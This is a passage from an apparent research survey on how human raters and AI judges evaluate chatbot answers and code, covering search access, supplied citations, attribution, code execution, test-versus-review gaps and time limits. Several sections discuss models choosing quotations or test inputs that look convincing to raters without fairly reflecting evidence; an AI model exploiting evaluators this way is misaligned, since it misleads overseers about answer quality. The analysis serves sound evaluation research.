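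The quality of search results fits the evidence better. In study 5, people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched, while those who saw only very reliable sites were not. However, Aslett and colleagues did not assign good and bad results at random. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste the headline into the search engine, and they may also have been easier to mislead. Resnick and colleagues excluded workers who failed a short political knowledge quiz, and those who passed may have found better pages. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, also found a benefit, with 104 people's average credibility rating for misleading videos falling from 2.2 to 1.9 after an internet search. Aslett's study 4 also covered the pandemic and found the opposite, so the subject alone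 does not determine whether search helps.

The two teams also measured different things. A correlation depends on which articles a person rates as more misleading than others, and is not affected by how lenient the person is overall. If searching lowered every rating by one point on Resnick's scale, workers would be more forgiving of false articles, but their correlation with journalists would stay the same. Aslett and colleagues counted how many false articles people accepted, so the same leniency would show up as harm in their results. Searching could therefore have improved how people ranked articles while making them too trusting.

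Disagreement among the fact-checkers adds more uncertainty. Their kappa was only 0.42, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching did less harm when more of them agreed that an article was false. Some people who changed their answer to "true" may have been agreeing with a minority of the fact-checkers.

I would put most weight on the quality of results and the difference in measures.

 

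Neither rules out the other, and an experiment that assigned people to good or bad search results at random could separate them.

Workers in Roitero and colleagues' experiment were closer to the position of someone rating a chatbot, who usually faces claims that no fact-checker has ruled on. The researchers used 180 statements by American and Australian politicians and removed from the search results the two organisations that had supplied the expert verdicts, though at least one other fact-checking site remained. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales. Agreement between workers was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.07 and 0.13, where 0 means chance. Their average judgment still separated broadly true statements from broadly false ones once the researchers had merged the six expert categories for the American statements into two, but it did poorly at distinguishing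 neighbouring categories such as "false" and "barely true". Every worker had the search engine, so the experiment can't show how much search contributed. Practice may also help. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports that workers' judgments improved over time in longer studies.

### How the permitted source defines the label

Instructions to "check the facts" leave open which sources count. Min and colleagues settled this by definition. They treated a statement's truth as relative to a source that users trust, and scored an answer y by the share of its atomic facts that the source supports:

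f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) · Σ_a 1[a is supported by C]

Here A_y is the list of facts in the answer, C is the permitted source, and the bracket equals 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that no one could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

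Min and colleagues had annotators check chatbot-written biographies against English Wikipedia. Annotators who labelled the same facts agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the chatbot. A narrow source makes labels more reliable because raters have less to disagree about, but it also means that a fact labelled "not supported" may still be true. Of 30 facts with that label that the researchers examined, only 13 were contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. In seven cases, annotators had inferred an error because Wikipedia didn't mention the claim. For example, one chatbot listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's credits, and neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. Another three labels were annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page.

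SAFE, an automated fact-checker that Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, runs several searches and decides whether the results support it. SAFE's verdicts matched those of Min's annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues then rechecked 100 of the disagreements using the whole web. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the annotators in 19, and concluded that language models can outperform human raters.

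But the annotators had answered a different question. If a fact appears on a film website but not in Wikipedia, "not supported" is correct under Min's definition but wrong under SAFE's, and the researchers who settled the disagreements used SAFE's. Some of the 76 wins were probably real annotator mistakes, since Min and colleagues found such mistakes themselves, but the total doesn't separate these from disagreements caused by the Wikipedia limit. The comparison shows that a model with Google can beat people limited to Wikipedia at predicting what people with the whole web will decide. To show that it beats human raters in general, Wei and colleagues would have needed to give the raters Google too.

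*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair test. Three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and their majority verdict became the gold label. SAFE agreed with it on 84% of facts, while the automated version of FActScore, which relied on a single Wikipedia page, agreed on 70%. In an example from the paper, the director of *The Devil's Advocate* is missing from the actor Lanny Flaherty's page but appears on the film's own page. The paper's own checker consults Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only if that fails. It agreed with the gold label on 89% of facts, with fewer searches than SAFE, which runs five per fact. Zhao and colleagues attribute SAFE's lower agreement partly to search snippets that lack context and mislead the model. Much the same happened to Aslett's human searchers.

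The choice of source also affects comparisons over time. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies checked only against Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues, who also accepted evidence from the wider web, later found support for 90% to 95% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies. The newer model is surely more accurate, but we can't tell by how much from these two scores.

A newer checker has since outperformed SAFE. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested both on claims from long research reports written by AI, where the evidence is often spread across whole papers. SAFE was right on 56% of the claims, less than the score of about 60% it would have got by calling every claim supported. The paper's own checker, which reads the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83% with the same underlying model and 87% with a newer one. Those two scores are somewhat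 inflated, because experts had revised the test's labels after reviewing that checker's arguments.

### Where search cannot replace expertise

Search works best when some page states the answer and the rater can recognise it. Rein and colleagues built GPQA, 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so that the answers would be hard to find by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Skilled people from outside the relevant field spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right. Experts in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised.

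With four options, guessing alone gets 25% of the questions right. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

GPQA's questions are deliberately hard to look up, harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. One subset, GPQA Diamond, widens the gap between experts and non-experts further, because it keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out. Later models have improved so much that a non-expert with a browser is now a poor judge of their answers to such questions. Even after half an hour of searching, that rater would choose between two technical arguments mostly by how convincing they sound.

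Experts can also struggle when there is a lot to check. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists verify AI research reports on questions the specialists had posed in their own fields. The reports included hidden test claims with known answers, and specialists working without AI help judged only 60.8% of these correctly, despite high confidence. Of the 143 test claims in the final set, 120 contained a planted error, so the figure mainly reflects how often specialists missed mistakes. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds of reviewing evidence gathered by AI agents.

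## Raters who judge from sources supplied to them

A developer can spare raters the search by showing them evidence with the answer, usually quotations or links, and telling them to judge by it. This changes what they judge. A rater given a quotation only has to decide whether it gives 1861 as the year the Post Office Savings Bank opened, while a rater with a search engine tries to establish whether the bank did open that year.

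### The instructions for WebGPT and GopherCite

The practice of giving raters sources to judge from goes back to two question-answering systems. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search for answers with Bing. The model could save passages as it browsed and cite them in its answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

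Raters compared two answers, each with its own references, in seven steps. They read the question and flagged it if it made no sense. They then read the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy those references were, and marked each claim for support and relevance. They did the same for the second answer. Then they compared the two on several qualities, such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information, and chose the more useful answer overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Unsupported information ranked first in the suggested priorities, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

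The instructions did not require raters to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues considered difficult and subjective. Each comparison still took about ten minutes, so all 21,500 or so took roughly 3,600 hours. Training used only the final choice, not the trustworthiness ratings or the marks on individual claims. For most of the project, raters could skip those ratings and marks on nine tasks out of ten.

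*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a single quotation. The software forces the quotation to match the retrieved page word for word, so raters didn't have to wonder whether it was genuine. Raters compared two answers, each shown with its quotation and the page's title. They ticked "plausible" if the answer would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and "supported" if the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The instructions ruled out Google Search and told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, but a rater who happened to know that an answer was false was not supposed to tick "supported". If only one answer earned both ticks, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they could decide on less important grounds, such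 as which answer gave them less to read.

### Attribution as a construct

In both schemes, "supported" depends on both the source and what the rater already knows. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter definition. A sentence s, read at time t, is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

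Many sentences in a conversation can't be put to that test until the annotator has worked out their full meaning from the earlier turns. For example, "he was 25 years old" may mean that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The annotator compares that full meaning with the source, which here gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date. Annotators first decide whether they understand the answer without seeing the source, because the source might fill gaps that the answer left. They then read the source and check every part of the answer against it, and the whole answer fails if any detail is unsupported.

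Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, and leave that to a separate check. They regard attribution as necessary but not sufficient for good text.

In one of their examples, the answer is true but unsupported. A user asks which musical contains the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" and is told that it comes from Rodgers and Hammerstein's 1945 musical *Carousel*. The source, a passage about Liverpool Football Club, mentions the musical but not the year. An answer would be supported but false if a chatbot told the teacher that the Savings Bank opened in 1871 and quoted a web page with the same mistake.

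| Basis of the label | Bank opened in 1871, quoting a page with that error | *Carousel* dates from 1945, citing a page without the year |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, after a successful search | False | True |
| WebGPT's instructions | Supported, if the rater considers the page reliable | Unsupported, unless the rater considers the year common knowledge |
| GopherCite's instructions | Supported, unless the rater knows the right year | Not supported |
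| Attribution | Attributable | Not attributable |

Raters can use their own knowledge to accept a claim that has no reference under WebGPT's rule, but only to reject a claim that has one under GopherCite's. Under the newer attribution test, their knowledge should not affect the judgment, except where they need it to understand the text.

Raters don't always apply such rules strictly. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's slogan. Raters marked the answer as both plausible and supported. Their comments suggest they could tell that such claims weren't true, and the instructions required them not to mark an answer as supported in that case.

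The question came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to the test's questions both supported and plausible. Menick and colleagues also had raters judge the same answers without the quotations, using the test's own lists of correct and incorrect answers, and those raters judged only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore supported and plausible but not truthful. TruthfulQA's questions are meant to draw out false answers, so the gap should be much smaller in ordinary use.

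The raters behind the lower figure also judged from a supplied source, an answer key, and did no research. But the people who wrote the key didn't know what GopherCite would answer, whereas GopherCite picked its own quotations.

### Evidence chosen by the model under judgment

A quotation is weaker evidence when the model has chosen it to support its own answer. Suppose 60% of pages on a topic state a claim if it is true, and 10% state it if it is false. If a rater who considers the claim equally likely to be true or false opens one page at random and finds the claim there, the probability that it is true rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

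Now suppose the model reads ten pages and quotes one that agrees with it. If the claim is true, the model will almost certainly find such a page. If the claim is false and the pages err independently, it will still find one with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A rater who sees the quotation should then be only 1 / (1 + 0.65), or 61%, confident that the claim is true. If the model reads twenty pages, that falls to 53%, barely above the 50% the rater started with. The rater can't tell these cases apart, because the screen doesn't show how many pages the model passed over.

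GopherCite selected its evidence in a similar way. In one version, it wrote 64 candidate answers using several of the pages that Google returned, and a reward model trained on raters' judgments picked the best. On a set of factual questions, raters found 80% of the answers picked this way supported and plausible, compared with 50% when the first answer was used. Much of the gain probably came from better answers, but a rater who sees only the selected quotation can't tell how much came from more persuasive evidence.

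Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards a model for citing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. The quotation can be accurate, and the rater would need to look at other sources to discover the problem. Both teams suggest training a second model to find evidence against the answer.

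Sometimes no source states the true answer. Hardly anyone has written a page denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model that must quote something can find better quotations for the false answer. But GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%. Negative claims are more generally hard to support with a quotation. A model would have to list every president's occupations to support "No US President was ever an AI researcher". A rater who follows the instructions must mark such an answer as unsupported if it has only a short quotation, and training on that label steers the model towards claims that somebody has already written down.

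### Links that voters may not have opened

WebGPT and GopherCite showed raters the relevant passage. When an answer has only links, the rater must click to see any evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences under these conditions on a public website. Visitors asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. In seven weeks the site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from people in 136 countries.

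To find which features of an answer were associated with winning, the researchers added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, changing r_A − r_B to r_A − r_B + β · d. Here r_A and r_B are the two models' overall scores, d is the normalised difference between their answers on a feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so if two models have equal overall scores, a d of one unit corresponds to a 55% win rate for the model whose answer has more citations.

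They then checked whether the citations supported the text. For about 800 conversations, an AI model read the cited pages and labelled each pair of claim and citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts validated a subset of these labels. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, both equivalent to a win rate of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

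These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations of every kind, so length could explain part of both coefficients. Some "irrelevant" citations led to pages on a related subject, or to pages from which the model had inferred slightly too much, and a voter might still find such pages useful. The voters also asked the questions themselves, so they are good judges of whether an answer suits them, but not necessarily of how well it is sourced.

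The obvious explanation is that voters saw the links but didn't open them. The links were clickable, but Miroyan and colleagues do not report how many voters clicked, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell. Suppose answers with irrelevant links win 60% of the time among voters who don't open them and 30% among voters who do. If one voter in ten opens them, the overall win rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30%, or 57%. The overall rate would also be 57% if nobody opened the links and just seeing them produced that rate. In the first case, answers with irrelevant links win more than half the time as long as fewer than a third of voters open them.

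A tool that raters have but don't use may still affect their labels, because its presence can make an answer look trustworthy. Menick and colleagues tested a similar case when they compared GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers. Both kinds of answer cited web pages, which the researchers told raters not to visit. Raters could guess a page's reliability from its address or title, and one suggested criterion was how convincing the answer was. GopherCite won 42.9% of these comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. That figure measures how well a cited answer reads to raters who haven't opened its sources.

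### Why developers supply sources anyway

The main argument for supplying sources is that raters would find many claims too hard to check without them. Nakano and colleagues point out that judging accuracy without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. To compare WebGPT's answers with Reddit's most popular ones, they removed WebGPT's references, hired new raters and asked them to search for any claim that wasn't obvious. These raters preferred WebGPT 69% of the time. Raters who had references preferred it 56% of the time, but over answers that people had written with the same browsing tool. These figures don't isolate the effect of the references, because the competing answers also differed. The researchers put more trust in the second comparison, partly because its raters had references to check claims against.

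Supplied sources should also make labels more consistent, since a developer can give more precise instructions for comparing a claim with a passage than for establishing whether the claim is true. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, but there was no matched group of raters working without references, so this doesn't show that sources improved agreement. GopherCite's developers got consistency partly by keeping only raters who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. Only 24 of the first 100 candidates qualified.

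Raters can disagree even when they only have to compare a claim with a passage. Rashkin and colleagues describe an answer about an award to Ann Veneman. The source referred to her only as "she" and "veneman", and three of five annotators decided that it did not support the answer. Agreement can also rise because raters make the same errors, which Resnick's experiment suggested may happen when they read the same few links.

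The strongest practical advantage of supplying sources may be that someone else can check the label later. An auditor with the answer and the quotation can repeat the rater's judgment years afterwards, whereas a search may return different pages the following week. But the audit would check only whether the quotation supports the answer.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collect judgments both with and without the evidence for a search feature on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. The feature writes answers from users' posts and web pages. AI judges score the answers during training, and human annotators help calibrate those judges. A "blind" group sees only the query and the answer, to reflect a user's experience. An "assisted" group also sees citations to the evidence and the AI judges' reasoning, so that it can catch plausible-sounding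 errors. The groups are separate because annotators who have read the AI's reasoning may trust it too much. Senior experts decide when the groups' scores conflict.

Wu and colleagues treat these conflicts as a sign that their standards need improvement. Some may have a simpler cause, since an answer can please a reader and still misreport its sources. In those cases, both groups correctly answer the questions they were asked. The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence, because the assisted group sees the AI's reasoning too. Adding a third group that sees the citations but not the reasoning would separate the two effects.

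## Calculators and running the code

Running a program or working a sum on a calculator gives the rater evidence that the model didn't select. A model that cites sources can select quotations that make its answer look good, but it doesn't control what its code does with an input the rater picks. A run covers only the inputs someone tried, though, and it draws the rater's attention to whatever appears on the screen.

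Raters who can't run code have to simulate it in their heads. For the teacher's script, that means imagining a list of deposits, adding them up and dividing by how many there are. A careful reader can do this, but hardly anyone can do it for several hundred lines that draw a web page. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each wrote a gallery website. Both pieces of code looked reasonable when read, but running them made it obvious that one produced an attractive, working grid of images and the other fell short.

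### What a run can establish

A crash proves that the program fails on that input, but a clean run is much weaker evidence that the program works. Suppose half of all scripts like the teacher's crash on an empty list, and 2% of the lists people give them are empty. A rater who tries five typical lists will catch a faulty script with probability 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. If all five runs succeed, the probability that the script is faulty falls only from 50% to 47%. A rater who thinks to try an empty list will learn in one run whether the script has this fault.

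People who can run code often don't think to try an input that would expose a bug. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), 15 participants judged sets of five AI-written versions of a short Python function, four of which had bugs. They could copy the code into their own programming environment and run it. With only their own checks, they got 40% of the tasks right. They got 84% right when an assistant first had them say whether each of two test cases should pass, then removed the versions that contradicted their answers. Some of that gain must come from having fewer versions to judge, but the mistakes people made on their own suggest that the choice of inputs mattered too. On one task, a participant ran nothing, and two others wrote tests that didn't expose the bug.

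The rater also has to know what the program should output. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Every participant accepted 0 when the assistant proposed it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. A rater who expected 3 would run a correct program and mark it wrong.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) compared ordinary running with a display that shows the program's intermediate values beside the code. Nine of the 17 participants could only run the code the ordinary way. All six failures to judge the code correctly came from that group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Three of the failures involved a program that should have settled ties alphabetically and didn't. One participant never ran it. The other two ran it only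 on the supplied input and overlooked the tie in it, and one of them had believed the program handled ties because of a comment in the code.

Sometimes the model chooses the inputs used to test its code. For languages such as C++ and Java, BigCodeArena, the website that Zhuo and colleagues built, instructs its models to write programs that need no user input and print the results of example test cases. A voter who runs such a program without editing it sees the cases the model picked, much as GopherCite's raters saw the quotation GopherCite picked. Voters can edit the code to try other cases, but that takes more effort.

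### The votes in BigCodeArena

Visitors to BigCodeArena ask for a program and receive one from each of two anonymous models. The site shows the results side by side once both programs have finished running, so speed doesn't sway the vote. Visitors can click through the results, edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one model, declare a tie or reject both. The site collected about 14,000 conversations in five months, from the public and 15 volunteer programmers. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run.

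Two experienced programmers later rejudged 470 of these comparisons, running all the code and taking up to ten minutes for each. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. This is good reliability for preference data, but the programmers had the same tools as the voters, so their agreement can't show what running the code added.

The evidence on running the code comes from AI judges. Zhuo and colleagues had 15 models predict the votes as A, B or a tie, first from the code alone and then with the programs' output, error messages and screenshots. Thirteen were more accurate with the added information. The table gives the share of votes that each of six judges predicted correctly.

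| AI judge | Code only | Code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The two InternVL3 models did worse with more information, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to instability in handling text and images together. Like human raters, AI raters need to be able to use a tool's results.

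Zhuo and colleagues see the gains as support for collecting human votes with execution. However, every voter could see the code run, so judges who received the output had evidence that the voters also had. Agreement would probably have risen even if execution had misled the voters, for example by showing them an attractive page with a hidden bug. The comparison between SAFE and annotators limited to Wikipedia had a similar flaw.

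The judges' instructions also changed between the two conditions. Without output, judges were told to focus "purely on code quality, structure, and theoretical correctness". With output, they were told to consider the results and the visual rendering as well. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking the judges a question closer to the one voters answered.

The gains also varied by type of task. Among the 13 judges that improved, the average gain was about 14 points for diagrams, 7 for problem solving and scientific computing, 5 for games, and 3 for web design and creative coding. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains as smaller for problem solving than for games, but their figures show the reverse. The small gain for web design is surprising because a page's appearance is hard to judge from code. A likely reason is that the judges saw only an initial screenshot, while voters could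 click buttons and fill in forms. The figure for diagrams is less certain because diagrams made up only 3% of prompts.

BigCodeArena can't show how much running code changes human labels, because no matched group of people voted on the same programs without running them. Comparing its rankings with those of other sites doesn't settle the question. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.68 with the coding ranking on Chatbot Arena, where voters see only text, and at 0.50 with the ranking on WebDev Arena, where they see working web pages. The correlation with WebDev Arena rose to 0.68 when Zhuo and colleagues used only their own site's basic web pages. Differences in what people asked for seem to affect these correlations at least as much as whether the code ran. A proper test would randomly assign people to vote on the same pairs of programs with or without running the code, and compare both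 sets of votes with test results that neither group had seen.

### What doesn't appear on the screen

Some qualities of a program are hard to observe by running it. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), 18 developers compared pairs of programs, with three developers judging each pair. The gold labels came from test suites for correctness, a count of processor instructions for speed, and, for security, a static analyser, which scans code for known weaknesses without running it. A majority verdict of no difference scored half a point. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the published scores.

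| Quality | Score | Pairs with no clear choice | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

Developers were most confident about correctness, partly because they could test it by hand. They scored low on security mainly because they saw no difference between the programs; when they did choose one, they were usually right. Running the programs normally would rarely have helped, because a program that lets an attacker in can work perfectly for everyone else. The difference was visible in the code, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the secure version 98.1% of the time. For judging security, a static analyser would help more than a run button.

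A rater's label can shift towards whatever the rater can see, even if the rater's tastes stay the same. Suppose program A is easier to maintain, which the rater values at 1, and program B looks better, which the rater values at 0.6. A rater who only reads the code can't tell which program looks better and assumes they look equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance of winning. A rater who only runs the programs sees B's better looks but not A's cleaner code, so A's chance falls to 35%. A rater who does both gives A a lead of 0.4 and picks it 60% of the time. Running the programs made the label less faithful to the rater's own values because it replaced reading the code instead of adding to it.

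Seeing a program's values seems to replace some reading of its code. On one task in the live programming study, participants who could see intermediate values spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel of suggested code, compared with 30% for the others. Several said they cared less about the code when they thought the program had to work only once. That is sensible for a throwaway script, but not for a program that someone will maintain for years.

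More than a third of BigCodeArena's prompts were about web design, so voters had good reason to look at the screen. In one conversation, a user asked for an event planner, entered a test event to see whether the form worked, then complained that the interface was "very boring looking" and asked for emojis and brighter colours. Of about 5,600 recorded sessions in which people used a program's interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, suggest that visual fidelity may be decisive in web design tasks. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) raises the possibility that human votes give too little weight to robustness and to how easily someone can extend the code.

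In *WebCraftBench* (2026), automated scores agreed with human votes on 168 of 197 pairs of web applications. Among the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, they disagreed only once, when the human vote went to a polished application that crashed on its main function over a plainer one that worked. One case can't show how often this happens, but several annotators had reviewed the votes, so a careless click is unlikely to explain it. Across individual applications, the AI-assigned scores for looks and usability had a correlation of only 0.36, so appearance is a poor guide to whether an application is pleasant to use.

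Instructions can limit this variation. *WebCoder* (2026) told annotators to check every requirement before considering appearance, and to reject outright any application that failed to start. But the annotators worked from screenshots. They could confirm that a button was there, but they could tell what it did only if they had a screenshot taken after someone pressed it.

### Passing tests and passing review

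Developers can also write tests in advance and run them automatically. These tests are more systematic than a rater's improvised checks, but a program can pass all of them and still be unfit for use. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has compared test results with human review of changes to open-source software.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still had a fault in its core function. The reviewers estimated that fixing a submission that passed would take 26 minutes on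 average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. The sample was small, and METR's staff stood in for the projects' maintainers.

A larger study addressed both problems. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on automated tests, and roughly half the patches that passed would not have been merged. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so current agents may do better.

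Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. They rejected others because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which are failures the tests were meant to catch but missed. The maintainers found these faults by reading the code. They had fewer tools than usual, since they couldn't run the project's own tests and knew only that the patches had passed an automated grader.

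Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. This seems to have had little effect on METR's results. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found only one valid patch across 27 issues.

Maintainers' decisions are also flawed labels of quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected submissions from AI agents and found signs of technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the reasons for the rest were unclear. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), failed builds or tests accounted for 17% of 600 rejections, and in some other cases the maintainers didn't want the feature. A developer who trained a reward model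 on these decisions could teach it to penalise a good patch because someone else had already submitted the same fix.

### Calculators and worked solutions

Mathematics examiners must also choose what to measure. England's GCSE mathematics exam, usually taken at 16, has one paper that bans calculators and two that allow them. In Lovett's terms, arithmetic is a target skill on the first paper and mostly an access skill on the others.

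The effect of a calculator can also differ from question to question. With a calculator, a pupil can work out 2,000 × 1.04^10 just by pressing the right keys. If the question asks what £2,000 will be worth after ten years at 4%, the pupil still has to recognise compound interest. If it asks whether 3/7 is larger than 4/9, the pupil can compare 0.43 with 0.44 instead of reasoning about fractions. Researchers can measure these effects by randomly assigning pupils to take the same questions with or without calculators. A similar experiment with raters would need to report results separately for each kind of error.

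For a worked solution, the effect of a calculator depends on whether the label concerns the result or the reasoning. Suppose a chatbot simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. A calculator gives 0.25 for both fractions, so a rater who checks only the result will approve an invalid method. If the chatbot instead uses compound interest correctly but swaps two digits and gives £2,690 instead of £2,960, the calculator shows that the result is wrong, although the reasoning is sound. Developers who want to reward good reasoning should ask raters to judge each step and to use the calculator to help them read the solution, not as a substitute for reading it.

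Calculators also matter less when a rater compares two answers than when they judge a single answer. A rater who works out the teacher's savings by hand and gets £2,930 instead of the correct £2,960 will still prefer an answer of £2,960 to one of £2,800. If the same rater has to mark £2,960 as right or wrong, they may reject it.

A rater's small errors add up over a long solution. Suppose a solution has ten arithmetic steps and an unaided rater has a 3% chance of misjudging each one. The rater will label all ten correctly 74% of the time. If a calculator cuts the error rate per step to 0.3%, that rises to 97%. Three unaided raters voting on each step would also reach about 97% if their errors were independent, so here the calculator mainly saves paying for two more raters.

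## Time limits

Raters need time to use their tools. Even without tools, they need time to read both answers, and on a second reading they may notice something they missed on the first. Extra time often improves their judgments, but sometimes it makes no difference, and in a few experiments raters did better with less time.

### Deciding when convinced

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model. The rater starts undecided and gathers evidence moment by moment. On average the evidence leans towards the better answer at a rate v, called the drift, but random noise of size s makes the running total wander. The rater chooses A when the total reaches a threshold a, and B when it falls to −a. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give the two standard results, written here for a pair in which A is better:

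P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with r_A − r_B equal to 2av/s². How much higher a reward model learns to score A than B therefore depends on how much evidence raters wanted before deciding and how strongly the evidence favoured A. The table compares three raters, with s set to 1 and time in seconds.

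| Rater | Drift v | Threshold a | Chooses A | Lead of A in r | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 5 | 73% | 1 | 23 s |
| More cautious | 0.1 | 10 | 88% | 2 | 76 s |
| Better informed | 0.2 | 5 | 88% | 2 | 19 s |

A tool that takes the rater straight to the relevant fact raises the drift, which is the rate at which the rater accumulates evidence. An instruction to be careful raises the threshold, which is the amount of evidence the rater needs before choosing a label. An informed rater and a cautious rater can therefore produce the same labels, and only the time they take could distinguish them.

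Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, treat the threshold as a measure of caution that depends on both the person and the task. If the threshold is unknown but constant, a developer can still learn the rewards up to a scale factor, which preserves the ranking of answers. But caution that varies by subject distorts the learned rewards. For example, if raters are twice as cautious about medical answers as about poems, the reward model will learn differences in reward that are twice as large between medical answers, even where raters' preferences are equally strong.

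### Deciding at a deadline

Under a fixed deadline T, the rater chooses whichever answer is ahead when time runs out. With a constant drift, the chance of choosing the better one is

accuracy = Φ(v√T / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses a more general version of this formula for human operators who have to decide within a set time. If v/s is 0.1, a rater with 25 seconds is right 69% of the time and one with 100 seconds 84% of the time. Reaching 98% takes 400 seconds. Accuracy depends on the square root of time, so each further gain costs more than the last.

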